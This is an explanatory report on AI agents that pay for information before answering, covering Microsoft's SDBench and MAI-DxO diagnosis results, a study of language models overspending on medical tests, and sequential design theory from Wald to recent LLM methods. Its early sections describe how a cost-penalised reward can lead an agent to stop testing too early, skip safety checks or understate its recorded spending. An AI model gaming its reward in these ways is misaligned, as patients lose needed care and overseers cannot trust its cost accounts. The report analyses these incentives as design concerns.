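# Cost-aware information gathering by AI agents and the incentives it creates

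## What cost-aware agents are and how they are scored

A cost-aware agent is an AI system that can gather information at a cost before it commits to an answer, and whose makers judge it by both whether the answer is right and how much it spent. Examples include a medical program that orders blood work and scans before it names a disease, a search agent that pays for each query, and a coding agent that can spend ten minutes of computing time on a dry run before it changes a live database. In this report, a test is any action that gathers information at a cost, including asking a person a question.

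Cost-aware information gathering is older than language models. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) traces it in medicine to programs from the 1960s onward that chose tests using probability and decision theory and reached expert level in areas such as kidney disease, pathology and trauma care. Those programs never spread widely, largely because experts had to supply the probability of each finding under each disease by hand. A language model already contains a rough version of that knowledge, so the old design has become practical again.

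An agent that scores higher by spending less on information may stop gathering it too early, skip a check meant mainly to prevent a rare disaster, or make its recorded spending look smaller than the real cost. The strength of these incentives depends on the formula that combines accuracy and cost into a score, and on whether anyone uses that score to train the agent or only to evaluate it.

### The information-buying loop

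The agent begins with a list of possible answers, called its hypothesis set, and a probability for each. It chooses a test, incurs its cost, sees the result and revises the probabilities. Then it either chooses another test or gives its answer. Its stopping rule determines when it stops testing and answers.

Bayes' rule governs the revision. If *h* is a hypothesis and *x* a test result, then

P(h | x) = P(x | h) · P(h) / Σ P(x | h′) · P(h′),

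where the sum runs over every hypothesis in the set. Suppose a program is weighing two diseases, A at 70% and B at 30%, and can buy a $50 blood test that comes back positive in 90% of patients with B and in 20% of patients with A. On a positive result, B's share is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and A's is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. Dividing each by their sum puts B at about 66%. On a negative result, A rises to about 95%.

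Without the test, the program would answer A and be right 70% of the time. With it, the program answers B after a positive result and A after a negative one, and is right 83% of the time. This 13-point gain is the test's value of information, which is how much a test is expected to improve the outcome of the decision that follows it, before subtracting the test's cost. If the program would have answered A after either result, the $50 spent on the test would not have helped the decision.

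If the program never considered a third disease, C, the probability of C starts at zero and stays there whatever the blood test shows. Language models usually run the loop in words, with rough probabilities or none, and they have the same weakness.

### Why anyone wants a cost term

An agent scored on accuracy alone has no reason to stop testing as long as each new result might help a little. But real tests take money and time, and sometimes harm the patient. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025), Microsoft's announcement of its diagnostic system, gave the unsustainable rise in health costs as a motive. Remarks published by Medical Economics add that a model can reach the right diagnosis but still delay a stroke patient by an hour by considering possibilities that should not have been on its list.

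An October 2026 study in *NEJM AI*, led by Dvir Aran of the Technion, provides direct evidence that language models overspend when left to themselves. According to TechTarget's *AI's recommendations cost 3x more than physician care plans* (2026), the researchers gave 20 general-purpose language models 200 anonymised notes from outpatient and emergency visits. They compared the models' care plans with those of the physicians who had treated the patients. Separate language models extracted the orders from both sets of plans and priced them at 2026 Medicare rates. The care recommended by the models cost an average of $314 a visit, compared with $97 for the physicians. The lowest-cost model, at $209, was still more than twice as expensive as the physicians, and the highest-cost model reached $599.

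Diagnostic testing accounted for $176 of the models' figure and $71 of the physicians'. Much of the gap came from the two-thirds of visits in which the physician had seen no need for tests. The models added tests in 45% to 79% of those visits, often a routine panel such as a blood count or a thyroid test. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) puts the number of systems at 24 because it includes products built specifically for medicine. Those products were no more restrained than the general chatbots.

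The researchers also tried telling the models to be cost-conscious and, in another version, to be extremely unwilling to spend money. Both instructions reduced the cost of recommended care, but neither removed the excess.

The $217 difference includes both panels ordered out of habit and tests that someone should have ordered. TechTarget reports that nearly a fifth of the AI plans followed clinical guidelines and caught orders that the physician had omitted. The physicians had also seen the patients, while the models had only notes, and the comparison was with what a physician wrote down, not with what the patient turned out to need. A cost term penalizes needed and unneeded tests alike, because price alone does not distinguish them. Stanford Health Policy quotes Aran as wanting "systems that know what is enough", which are harder to specify than systems that spend less.

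### Reward, and what the reward measures

Training by reward is a much stronger way to make an agent take cost into account than an instruction in a prompt. The developer has the agent attempt many cases, and a program scores each attempt. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's weights (the internal numbers that determine its behaviour) to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more frequent. The method is useful because nobody has to specify how the agent should get a high score, but it can go wrong for the same reason.

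A simple reward for an agent that buys tests is

R = (1 if the answer is correct, otherwise 0) − λ × (dollars spent).

The second term is a cost penalty, which subtracts λ for each dollar spent. With λ set at 0.0001, a $1,000 scan lowers the agent's score by 0.1, so buying the scan improves its expected score only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. A developer could instead use accuracy per dollar, the share of correct answers divided by the money spent on tests, but this would reward quite different behaviour.

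Both need measurements. The developer wants the patient to get the right treatment without needless expense, pain or delay. The program has only a grade and a cost account, which is the record of what the agent spent, as the reward measures it. A measurable stand-in like this is called a proxy objective. Proxies often work tolerably well on behaviour that has never been optimised to score highly on them. For instance, dollars and discomfort tend to rise together, since a biopsy is more expensive and more painful than a question.

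Once a score is used for training, the algorithm reinforces whatever behaviour raises it, including behaviour the designers didn't intend. Suppose the score counts the cost of tests but not the patient's time. An agent that brings a patient back on four separate days for four cheap tests will then outscore an agent that settles the question in one expensive morning. Training will favour the four visits, even if the agent isn't trying to exploit the omission.

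### The Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, or SDBench, measures accuracy and cost over the whole diagnostic process. In the first version of their paper, a June 2025 preprint, Nori and colleagues built it from 304 consecutive cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks these teaching cases for their difficulty. The agent starts with two or three sentences about the patient, such as a woman's age, her symptoms (a sore throat and bleeding near her tonsils) and her lack of response to antibiotics. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a single, final diagnosis.

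The rest of the setup consists of two language models and a price lookup. One model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when the agent asks for it specifically. For example, it refuses a request for "blood work" but returns the result of a named blood count. If the agent orders something the original doctors never recorded, the gatekeeper generates a result consistent with the case. Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's responses and flagged eight as possibly problematic, but agreed after discussion that none gave away the diagnosis.

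The other model, the judge, compares the agent's diagnosis with the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counts as correct, since a diagnosis that close should leave the patient's treatment largely unchanged. Microsoft's in-house physicians checked the judge on 56 diagnoses from the best AI system and 56 from human doctors. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.70 for the AI's diagnoses and 0.87 for the doctors'. In four of the five disagreements the physicians thought the judge was too strict, so the accuracy figures are, if anything, slightly low.

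To price each test order, a language model translates it into standard US medical billing codes and looks them up in a 2023 price table from a large US health system. The codes matched more than 98% of orders, and a language model estimated the remaining prices. A flat fee of $300 per visit covers questions and physical examination. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that money is a proxy. They chose it because it often reflects other burdens, such as invasiveness and waiting time, and because a price discourages an agent from ordering every scan available.

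### The orchestrator and its budgets

Alongside the benchmark, the same researchers presented the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), a set of prompts and procedures that can work with almost any language model. A single model plays a panel of five doctors. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser chooses up to three tests that best distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger argues against the leading diagnosis and proposes tests that could refute it, to guard against premature closure, the habit of settling on an answer before seeking evidence that could overturn it. Dr. Stewardship looks for cheaper equivalents and vetoes expensive tests that would reveal little. Dr. Checklist checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

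After this debate the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if its certainty exceeds a threshold, gives its diagnosis. This stopping rule can only be as good as the panel's calibration, which is how closely its stated probabilities match how often its claims turn out to be true.

One transcript in the preprint shows the loop applied to a 63-year-old woman with breathlessness and swelling. The panel spent its first three turns on questions. It then ranked an immune disorder called IgG4-related disease first, the rare Erdheim–Chester disease second and lymphoma third. It ordered an inexpensive blood test for the IgG4 protein and, as a precaution, some cheap routine blood work. The IgG4 level came back normal (the gatekeeper had to invent the value). The panel moved Erdheim–Chester to first place and only then ordered a biopsy, together with X-rays of the leg bones and a genetic test on the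 same tissue. Dr. Stewardship approved the biopsy because the panel was following a rule that required proof from tissue.

Nori and colleagues ran MAI-DxO in five settings:

- Instant answer: a diagnosis from the opening sentences alone.
- Question only: the panel can ask but cannot order tests, so the bill is one visit.
- Budgeted: a separate model call tracks spending against a maximum, and the panel can cancel tests once it sees their estimated price.
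- Unconstrained: the full panel with no tracking and no limit.
- Ensemble: several unconstrained panels work in parallel, a further panel picks the best diagnosis, and the bill covers every distinct test that any of them ordered.

Explicit prices therefore reach the panel only in the budgeted setting. In the unconstrained one, cost enters through Dr. Stewardship's instructions and nowhere else.

### What the 2025 preprint found

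| Who or what diagnosed | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians, without references | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3, plain prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, budgeted | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, unconstrained | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, ensemble | 85.5% | $7,184 |

GPT-4o and o3 are OpenAI models from 2024 and 2025 that newer models have long since surpassed. The AI rows cover all 304 cases, but the physicians' row covers only the 56 most recent. The developers had kept those 56 aside as a hidden test set, and the AI systems tended to do somewhat better on them than on the whole collection.

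The budgeted panel spent roughly half as much as the unconstrained one and was two percentage points less accurate. Accuracy fell further as budgets tightened. With o3, the unconstrained panel's reduction in spending relative to the plain prompt was statistically significant, but its gain in accuracy was not. The accuracy gains were larger with weaker models and averaged 11 percentage points across models from several companies.

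The orchestrator's share of the savings is less clear than the table suggests. The plain prompt tells the model to ask enough questions and order enough tests to reach a diagnosis, but it does not mention cost. With that prompt, o3 spent $7,850 a case. Some of the difference must come from telling the model that money matters, so a fairer baseline would have been o3 with one sentence saying this added to its prompt. The *NEJM AI* result suggests that such a sentence would have closed part of the gap, but the cases in that study were too different to show how much.

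Better questions also helped. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Plain o3 focused on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and reached a wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available inside a hospital in its first round, asked the patient about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795. Nori and colleagues also had MAI-DxO make its requests one at a time instead of in batches, which cut the average bill from $5,084 to $3,991 and left accuracy on the hidden test set unchanged at 83.9%.

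Weaker models often spent little, and so looked thrifty, because they considered few diseases and never ordered the tests that would have confirmed or ruled out the others. The preprint calls this a false economy.

### The version in *Science*

Microsoft's researchers published the later version in *Science* on 22 October 2026. They tested the doctors more fairly and added 325 emergency-department records as new cases, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians, and 80.3% of the emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for the physicians.

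The physicians who scored 36.1% could consult textbooks and online references. In the preprint, the researchers had forbidden this because the answers to the published cases are on the internet. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives 22% for physicians without such help, close to the 20% reported in 2025. Looking things up therefore raised the physicians' score by about 14 points. The ban accounted for a good deal of the preprint's headline claim of "four times higher", though the gap between the AI system and the physicians is still very wide without it.

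EconoTimes reports that a cost-optimised version reached 81% on the NEJM cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with. The Chinese portal Phoenix (凤凰网), in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), cites Microsoft's figure of a half to a third of the physicians' cost. It also reports that the best results came with OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, with the orchestration adding to it. That fits the preprint, where plain o3 was already within a few points of the panel's accuracy.

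### Limits of the benchmark

SDBench is a text simulation in which patients don't get worse while the agent waits for a result and scans never come back blurred. Its scores do not establish that anyone's health would improve. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will use the system while physicians assess them independently.

The preprint compared the system with 21 generalist doctors, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals. In practice, these doctors might well have referred such cases to a specialist. The *Science* comparison also left out specialist teams. The figures therefore compare the system with one generalist working alone, and how it would perform against a hospital's full staff is unknown.

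For a study of cost, the most serious gap is that the NEJM set contains no healthy patients and none with a harmless complaint. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. The gap matters at least as much for measuring spending. The *NEJM AI* study found that the models' extra testing was concentrated in visits where the physician had ordered nothing. SDBench can hardly measure that kind of overspending, because its patients all have serious and puzzling diseases, for which ordering nothing is almost never the right decision. The emergency cases are more typical, but they too come from people who were worried or ill enough to go to hospital.

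The benchmark also does not measure much of what happens between the first question and the diagnosis. Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026) argue in *How to benchmark medical AI agents* that tests of medical agents should cover the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. SDBench measures resource use in dollars, so a risky biopsy and a harmless scan at the same price add the same amount to the total cost.

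### Scoring, prompting and training

None of the agents in the SDBench results were trained on accuracy per dollar. The benchmark reports accuracy and cost as separate numbers and plots them against each other, without combining them into a reward. MAI-DxO prompts an existing model and, according to the preprint, updates no weights. Its frugality is therefore evidence of how a capable model behaves when asked to be economical, but little evidence of how the same model would behave after a learning algorithm had reinforced economy over many thousands of cases.

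The developers refined their prompts and procedures while looking at results on 248 of the cases. This was a weak form of optimisation, because keeping the changes that improve a score slowly selects for that score. They held back the other 56 cases to check for this, and the advantage persisted there. That check guards against a design that fits only the cases its developers had seen, but not against a flaw in the cost account, because the same price lookup produced the numbers for both sets.

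Other developers can now optimise agents more strongly for the benchmark. Nori, Daswani and colleagues offer the code, access to the cases under licence or data agreement, and a separate training split for development on the benchmark's public web page, *SDBench*. In the workflow they describe for a new model, costs are calculated after the diagnostic run ends. A developer who wanted to train on the benchmark would have to include those costs in the agent's reward, and therefore decide how many dollars a correct diagnosis is worth.

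## How sequential design theory chooses tests and decides when to stop

Once a developer has decided how many dollars a correct diagnosis is worth, choosing tests becomes a mathematical problem. Sequential design theory is the branch of statistics that covers how to choose each test based on earlier results and when to stop. It has exact answers, most of them from the 1940s, for problems with two hypotheses and one repeatable test. When there are dozens of diseases and many tests at different prices, the theory provides approximate rules whose guarantees hold only under certain conditions.

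### Wald's sequential test

The theory grew out of American war research. QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* traces it to a question that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis took up at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, and that led Abraham Wald to the idea of sequential analysis. Standard practice fixed the number of observations in advance, so an inspector testing shells had to fire the whole quota even if the first few results were already conclusive.

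Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, made the number of observations depend on what they showed. The tester has two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, and keeps a running product of likelihood ratios:

L = [P(x₁ | H₁) / P(x₁ | H₀)] × … × [P(xₙ | H₁) / P(xₙ | H₀)].

Each factor measures how much more probable a result is under H₁ than under H₀. In the sequential probability ratio test, the tester accepts H₁ once L reaches an upper threshold, accepts H₀ once L falls to a lower one, and otherwise takes another observation.

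The thresholds depend on the error rates the tester will tolerate. Let *a* be the maximum allowed probability of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, and *b* that of accepting H₀ when H₁ is true. The upper threshold is then about (1 − b)/a and the lower about b/(1 − a). With both limits at 5%, the tester stops when the evidence favours one hypothesis by about 19 to 1. Such limits are error constraints, which cap the probability of a specified kind of mistake. The tester must meet them before trying to save money.

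*The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT course notes, derives limits on the error rates from the two thresholds. In every run that ends at the upper threshold, B, the results are at least B times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Adding up these runs shows that the chance of accepting H₁ when it is true, 1 − b, must be at least B times the chance of accepting it when it is false, *a*. So *a* cannot exceed (1 − b)/B. The same argument in reverse gives the limit for the lower threshold.

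The thresholds are approximate because the last result usually moves L somewhat past a threshold, which tends to make the test slightly more accurate than planned. One of the two error rates can still slightly exceed its limit, but their sum cannot exceed a + b.

### An example with tests that are right 80% of the time

Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely diseases. The agent can repeat a test that points to the right disease 80% of the time, and the results are independent. A result is four times as probable under the disease it points to as under the other (0.8 against 0.2), so each result multiplies or divides L by 4. Opposite results cancel, so L depends only on the lead, which is the number of results for one disease minus the number for the other. At a lead of *k*, the odds are 4ᵏ to 1, and an agent that answers at that point is right with probability 4ᵏ/(4ᵏ + 1).

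The average number of tests follows from a result in the MIT notes that bears Wald's name. Each test moves the lead one step towards the truth with probability 0.8 and one step away with probability 0.2, an average of 0.6 steps in the right direction. By Wald's identity, the average final position equals the average number of tests times the average step. A run that stops at a lead of *k* finishes *k* steps on the right side or *k* steps on the wrong side, so

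average number of tests = k × (2 × accuracy − 1) / 0.6.

| Stop at a lead of | Accuracy | Tests on average | Fixed number of tests for similar accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.94 | 5 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.85 | 9 to 11 |

Raising the required lead by one result takes about two more tests. The first increase adds 14 percentage points of accuracy, and the second adds only about four. Stopping at the required lead takes 40% to 50% fewer tests than a majority vote over a fixed number, because the agent runs few tests on patients whose results agree.

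Some patients need far more tests than the average. With a required lead of two, 68% of patients need just two tests, but about one in ten needs six or more. A run that ends four results to two justifies exactly as much confidence as one that ends two to nil. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, states the general principle that, for a Bayesian, the best final decision depends on the results and not on the rule that ended the testing.

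### The optimality theorem

No other procedure does better in this example. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved this in general, confirming an earlier conjecture. Any other procedure whose two error rates are no higher than those of a sequential probability ratio test needs at least as many observations on average, both when H₀ is true and when H₁ is true. The MIT notes describe this as unexpectedly strong. Even a tester willing to take more observations under one hypothesis cannot save any under the other.

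The theorem applies only when there are exactly two hypotheses and each gives a definite probability for every possible result. The observations must also be independent, come from the same distribution and all cost the same. Diagnosing even one patient breaks most of these conditions. The test minimises the average number of observations, although the notes also show that the chance of a run longer than *n* observations shrinks exponentially as *n* grows.

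The usual proof of the theorem needs observation costs and prior probabilities, although neither appears in the theorem itself. *Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from the same course, assigns a cost to each observation, a loss to each kind of mistake and a prior probability to each hypothesis. It then shows that, for a suitable choice of these numbers, Wald's test minimizes the sum of expected losses and expected observation costs. Finally, it lets the prior probability of one hypothesis shrink towards zero, so that only the number of observations under the other is left to compare. An agent with a cost penalty actually faces the problem of costs, losses and priors that the proof invents as an intermediate step.

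### What a test is worth

Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick (1949), in *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems*, set out that problem in general form. At every stage, the decision maker either stops and takes one of several actions or pays to continue sampling, and inappropriate actions have costs too. Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) later brought the same idea into engineering and business decisions. The value of information of a test *t* is

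VOI(t) = Σ P(x) · max E[U(d) | x] − max E[U(d)],

where the sum runs over the possible results *x*, each maximum runs over the available decisions *d*, and U(d) is the payoff of a decision. The first term is the average payoff of deciding after seeing the result, and the second is the payoff of deciding now. If one test is the only option before answering, the agent should buy it when its value of information exceeds its price.

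The value of information is never negative for an agent that can ignore a useless result. According to a theorem in *Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, a decision maker who can wait for free evidence that might change the decision does strictly better by waiting. When evidence isn't free, the formula gives the highest price worth paying for it. At a penalty of 0.0001 per dollar, a correct answer is worth $10,000. The earlier $50 blood test raises accuracy by 13 percentage points, so the agent should pay up to $1,300 for it.

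A single application of the formula can mislead when more tests are available. In the 80% example, an agent with a lead of one gains nothing from exactly one more test, since a contrary result would only restore the tie, yet the test may be worth buying for the sake of the one after it. The solution is to work backwards:

V(p) = the larger of (payoff from answering now) and (−c + Σ P(x | p) · V(pₓ)).

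Here *p* stands for the agent's current probabilities, pₓ for its probabilities after result *x*, *c* for the price of a test, and V for the expected payoff of behaving optimally from then on. V appears on both sides of the equation, so the calculation needs a starting point. Blackwell and colleagues started with procedures that allow a maximum number of tests. When the agent has no tests left, it can only answer, which makes V easy to compute. One can then find V with one test left, then with two, and so on, and finally remove the maximum. Computer scientists call this method dynamic programming.

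With $10,000 for a correct answer and $500 a test, the recursion gives these values for the 80% example:

| Current lead | Answer now | Buy another test and continue optimally |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $5,000 | $7,941 |
| 1 | $8,000 | $8,441 |
| 2 | $9,412 | $9,016 |

The middle row shows the calculation for a lead of one. The next result has a 68% chance of producing a lead of two, worth $9,412, and a 32% chance of restoring the tie, worth $7,941. The expected value, after subtracting $500 for the test, is $8,441. This is more than the $8,000 from answering immediately, so the agent runs another test, stopping once the lead reaches two.

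With two hypotheses, the best rule is always to continue testing while the probability of H₁ lies inside some interval and to stop when it leaves. This is the Bayesian form of Wald's test. The price of a test determines how wide the interval is. In the example, the agent should stop at a lead of two when a test costs between about $228 and $727, and at a lead of one when it costs between $727 and $3,000. Above $3,000, it should guess without testing. When the price rises from $500 to $1,000, the optimal error rate rises from 5.9% to 20%. A developer who sets only the value of a correct answer and the price of a test therefore also sets an error rate, perhaps without checking what it is.

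### Reducing uncertainty and improving a decision

To use the value-of-information formula, somebody has to supply a payoff for every combination of decision and truth. Dennis Lindley proposed a measure that does without payoffs, in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956). He measured uncertainty by Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p(h) · log p(h), which is zero when one hypothesis is certain and highest when all are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. The expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it:

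EIG(t) = H[p(h)] − Σ P(x) · H[p(h | x)].

A test can reduce uncertainty a great deal without improving the decision. Suppose a patient has bacterial infection A (45%), bacterial infection B (45%) or a fungal infection (10%). One antibiotic cures both bacterial infections, but the fungal infection needs a different drug. Two tests are available. The first always distinguishes A from B, but if the infection is fungal, it randomly indicates A or B. The second always shows whether the infection is fungal, but doesn't distinguish A from B.

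The first test has an expected information gain of 0.90 bits, almost twice the second test's 0.47 bits. But the patient gets the antibiotic whatever the first test's result, and the chance that this is the right drug stays at 90%, so the test's value of information for the treatment is zero. The second test raises the chance of giving the right drug from 90% to 100%.

The ranking reverses if the agent's task is to name the disease. Then the first test raises accuracy from 45% to 90%, and the second raises it only to 55%. So a developer who scores an agent on naming the disease gives the agent a reason to skip the test that would have protected the fungal patient. SDBench's lenient judge reduces this problem because it grades a diagnosis partly by its implications for treatment.

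Information gain still has practical advantages. It doesn't require a table of payoffs, which few developers have for a few thousand diseases. It also stays above zero when no single result could change the answer. In the 80% example, at a lead of one, the next test has a one-step value of $0 but an expected information gain of 0.18 bits.

### Choosing among different tests

When several kinds of test are available, solving the full recursion requires considering every order in which an agent might run them, and the number of orders grows very quickly. Theorists therefore looked for simpler rules that perform almost as well.

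Herman Chernoff's *Sequential Design of Experiments* (1959) contains one of the first. The experimenter finds the hypothesis that currently looks most likely, acts as though it were true, and chooses the test that should build up evidence against its closest rival fastest. The speed is the average log-likelihood ratio from one result, which statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(t) = Σ P(x | favourite, t) · log [P(x | favourite, t) / P(x | rival, t)].

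When no single test works well against every rival, Chernoff's procedure mixes tests in the proportions that build evidence fastest against the rival hardest to exclude. When prices differ, the natural criterion is D(t) divided by the price. Kawamura studied a case of this kind in *Asymptotic Behavior of Sequential Design with Costs of Experiments*, where two experiments have different prices and the aim is to get the most discriminating information per unit of cost.

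In the 80% example, one result carries an average of 1.2 bits of evidence. A result from a test that is right 90% of the time carries an average of 2.54 bits, so by Chernoff's criterion that test is worth a little over twice the price, or up to about $1,057 if the 80% test costs $500. This is consistent with the recursion, which shows that buying a single 90% test for $1,000 and then answering yields $9,000 − $1,000 = $8,000 on average, slightly more than the $7,941 from the best use of the 80% test.

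*The Sequential Design of Experiments for Infinitely Many States of Nature* (Albert, 1961) extended Chernoff's results to infinitely many hypotheses. Chernoff had already proved that his procedure is asymptotically optimal for a finite number, meaning that the ratio of its total cost to the lowest possible cost approaches one as tests become very cheap relative to the loss from a mistake. An agent that buys three or four expensive tests is far from that limit. From the first result onwards, the procedure also chooses each test as if the currently favoured hypothesis were true. If that hypothesis is wrong, the agent spends its early tests on the wrong comparison. This hardly matters if a hundred cheap tests remain, but it could determine the agent's conclusion if there are only three.

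### Pandora's box

Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) deals with another kind of search, in which each test examines a separate option and the searcher keeps only one. He imagined closed boxes, each with its own opening price and a prize of unknown size drawn from a known distribution. The searcher can stop at any time and take the best prize found so far.

Weitzman's solution gives each box a single number, its reservation value *z*, which satisfies

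c = E[max(v − z, 0)],

where *c* is the price of opening the box and *v* the prize inside. If the searcher already held a prize worth exactly *z*, paying to open the box and leaving it shut would be equally good. The optimal rule is to open boxes in descending order of reservation value, and to stop when the best prize in hand is at least as large as the highest reservation value among the boxes still closed.

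Suppose a coding agent has three ideas for speeding up a program, can try each at a price, and will keep the best:

| Idea | Gain | Price of trying it | Average gain minus price | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $60 for certain | $5 | $55 | $55 |
| B | $100 or nothing, 50% each | $10 | $40 | $80 |
| C | $200 with probability 20%, otherwise nothing | $10 | $30 | $150 |

The best order is C, B, A, the reverse of their ranking by average gain. It nets $84 on average, compared with $81 for an agent that tries A first and then searches optimally. A long shot is worth trying early because a success ends the search and a failure loses only the price of the trial.

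The rule scores each box separately. This works only if the prizes are independent, so that opening one box reveals nothing about the others, and if the searcher has to open a box before taking its prize. Diagnosis meets neither condition, because one blood test changes the probability of every disease on the list and the agent can always answer without testing.

Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, adapted the puzzle to language-model agents and dropped both conditions. Exactly one box holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a discount γ, or commit to a box without opening it. They state that the optimal policy is to commit to a box if its probability of holding the prize is above γ, and otherwise to check the most likely box. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, could follow this policy when its prompt contained the probabilities.

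The policy is right for two boxes, because one check always identifies the correct box and is therefore worth exactly γ. With more boxes, it can make the agent check too much, because a check is worth γ only if it is certain to be the last. Suppose γ = 0.6 and three boxes have probabilities of 0.59, 0.205 and 0.205. Committing to the first box immediately earns 0.59 on average. Under the policy, the agent instead checks that box and, if it is empty, has to check again, which lowers the average to 0.50.

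### When a greedy choice is good enough

An agent is greedy if it always buys the test that looks best one step ahead. In *Adaptive Submodularity* (2011), Daniel Golovin and Andreas Krause found a condition under which greedy agents do nearly as well as perfect planners. Write Δ(t | ψ) for the expected benefit of test *t* after a set of results ψ. The objective is adaptive submodular if

Δ(t | ψ) ≥ Δ(t | ψ′) whenever ψ′ contains all of ψ and possibly more.

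If a test's expected benefit never rises as other results come in and is never negative, a greedy agent that may buy a fixed number of tests achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the average benefit of the best possible policy. When prices differ, the greedy agent picks the test with the highest expected benefit per dollar.

Ruling out hypotheses with tests that are never wrong is one objective that qualifies. The benefit of a result is the total probability of the hypotheses it eliminates, and returns diminish because each hypothesis can be eliminated only once.

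Accuracy does not meet the condition for the 63% guarantee, because a test can become more valuable after earlier results. In the 80% example, the first test adds 30 percentage points of accuracy. After one result, the next test has no immediate benefit, but after two conflicting results the agent is back at a tie and the next test is worth 30 points again. Information gain also fails the condition, since it falls from 0.28 bits to 0.18 after one result and returns to 0.28 after two conflicting results. The guarantee therefore does not cover an agent that greedily maximises either quantity with unreliable tests, although greedy choice may still work well in practice.

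Golovin, Krause and Debajyoti Ray had offered a way round this in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (2010). They link every two hypotheses that require different decisions, weight each link by the product of the two hypotheses' probabilities, and score a test by the weight of the links its result cuts. This objective is adaptive submodular. Because it ignores distinctions that don't affect the decision, it also ranks the fungal test above the test for A against B.

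### Fitting a language model into the scheme

All these rules take the hypotheses and the probabilities as given. Recent work gets them from a language model. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, applied Lindley's measure to agents that ask questions, mainly in the game of 20 Questions. At each turn the method goes through the following steps:

1. The language model proposes a varied list of possible answers, such as famous people, that fit the conversation so far.
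2. The model proposes several candidate questions.
3. For each question, the program estimates the expected information gain from the model's own predictions of how the reply would depend on the hidden answer.
4. The program asks the question with the highest estimate and adds the reply to the history.

For the third step, the program computes Lindley's formula as the entropy of the predicted reply minus the average entropy of the reply once the hidden answer is known. Subtracting the second term lowers the score of questions whose replies would be hard to predict even if the answer were known. In an example from the paper, the player knows that the hidden person is male and was born in the 20th century. "Is this person European?" scores 0.97 − 0.17 = 0.80, because the candidates split about evenly between yes and no and the reply for each is clear. Asking whether the person prefers thrash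 metal to death metal scores 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01, because knowing who the person is would make the reply only slightly easier to predict.

The hardest part was keeping the model's beliefs consistent with what it had learned. Even GPT-4o, given the full history, regularly proposed candidates that earlier replies had ruled out, and it became too confident too soon. Both problems got worse as the conversation continued. Choudhury and colleagues therefore check each candidate against every past question and answer, reject any that don't fit, and give the rest equal probability. They report an average success rate 37.4 percentage points higher than when they simply prompted the model to ask questions. Success more than doubled in over half of the set-ups and fell in none.

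Assuming equal probabilities works in a guessing game, but in a clinic it would give a disease with a 1% chance the same weight as one with a 60% chance, and so change which tests look useful. The method also counts every question the same, whatever its price, and its score doesn't show when another question isn't worth asking.

Cooper, Wadhawan and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Language Model*, added prices and a stopping rule. Their method, CuriosiTree, gives each possible action the score

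EIG(action) − λ × cost(action)

and takes the action with the highest score. It gives a diagnosis when the probability of the leading one reaches a threshold τ, and abstains if it runs out of budget first. For two hypotheses, such a threshold amounts to Wald's test. In the 80% example, τ = 0.9 means stopping at a lead of two and τ = 0.95 means stopping at a lead of three. But λ influences only which action the agent takes next. The agent never compares the value of continuing with its price, so it goes on buying even when every available action has a negative score.

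Subtracting the cost can also lead to different choices than Chernoff's ratio. With λ = 0.1, the setting in the experiments, an action that gains 1 unit of information at a cost of 3 scores 0.7, while one that gains 0.4 at a cost of 1 scores 0.3, so subtraction favors the first. The ratio favors the second because it gains more information per unit of cost (0.4 versus 0.33).

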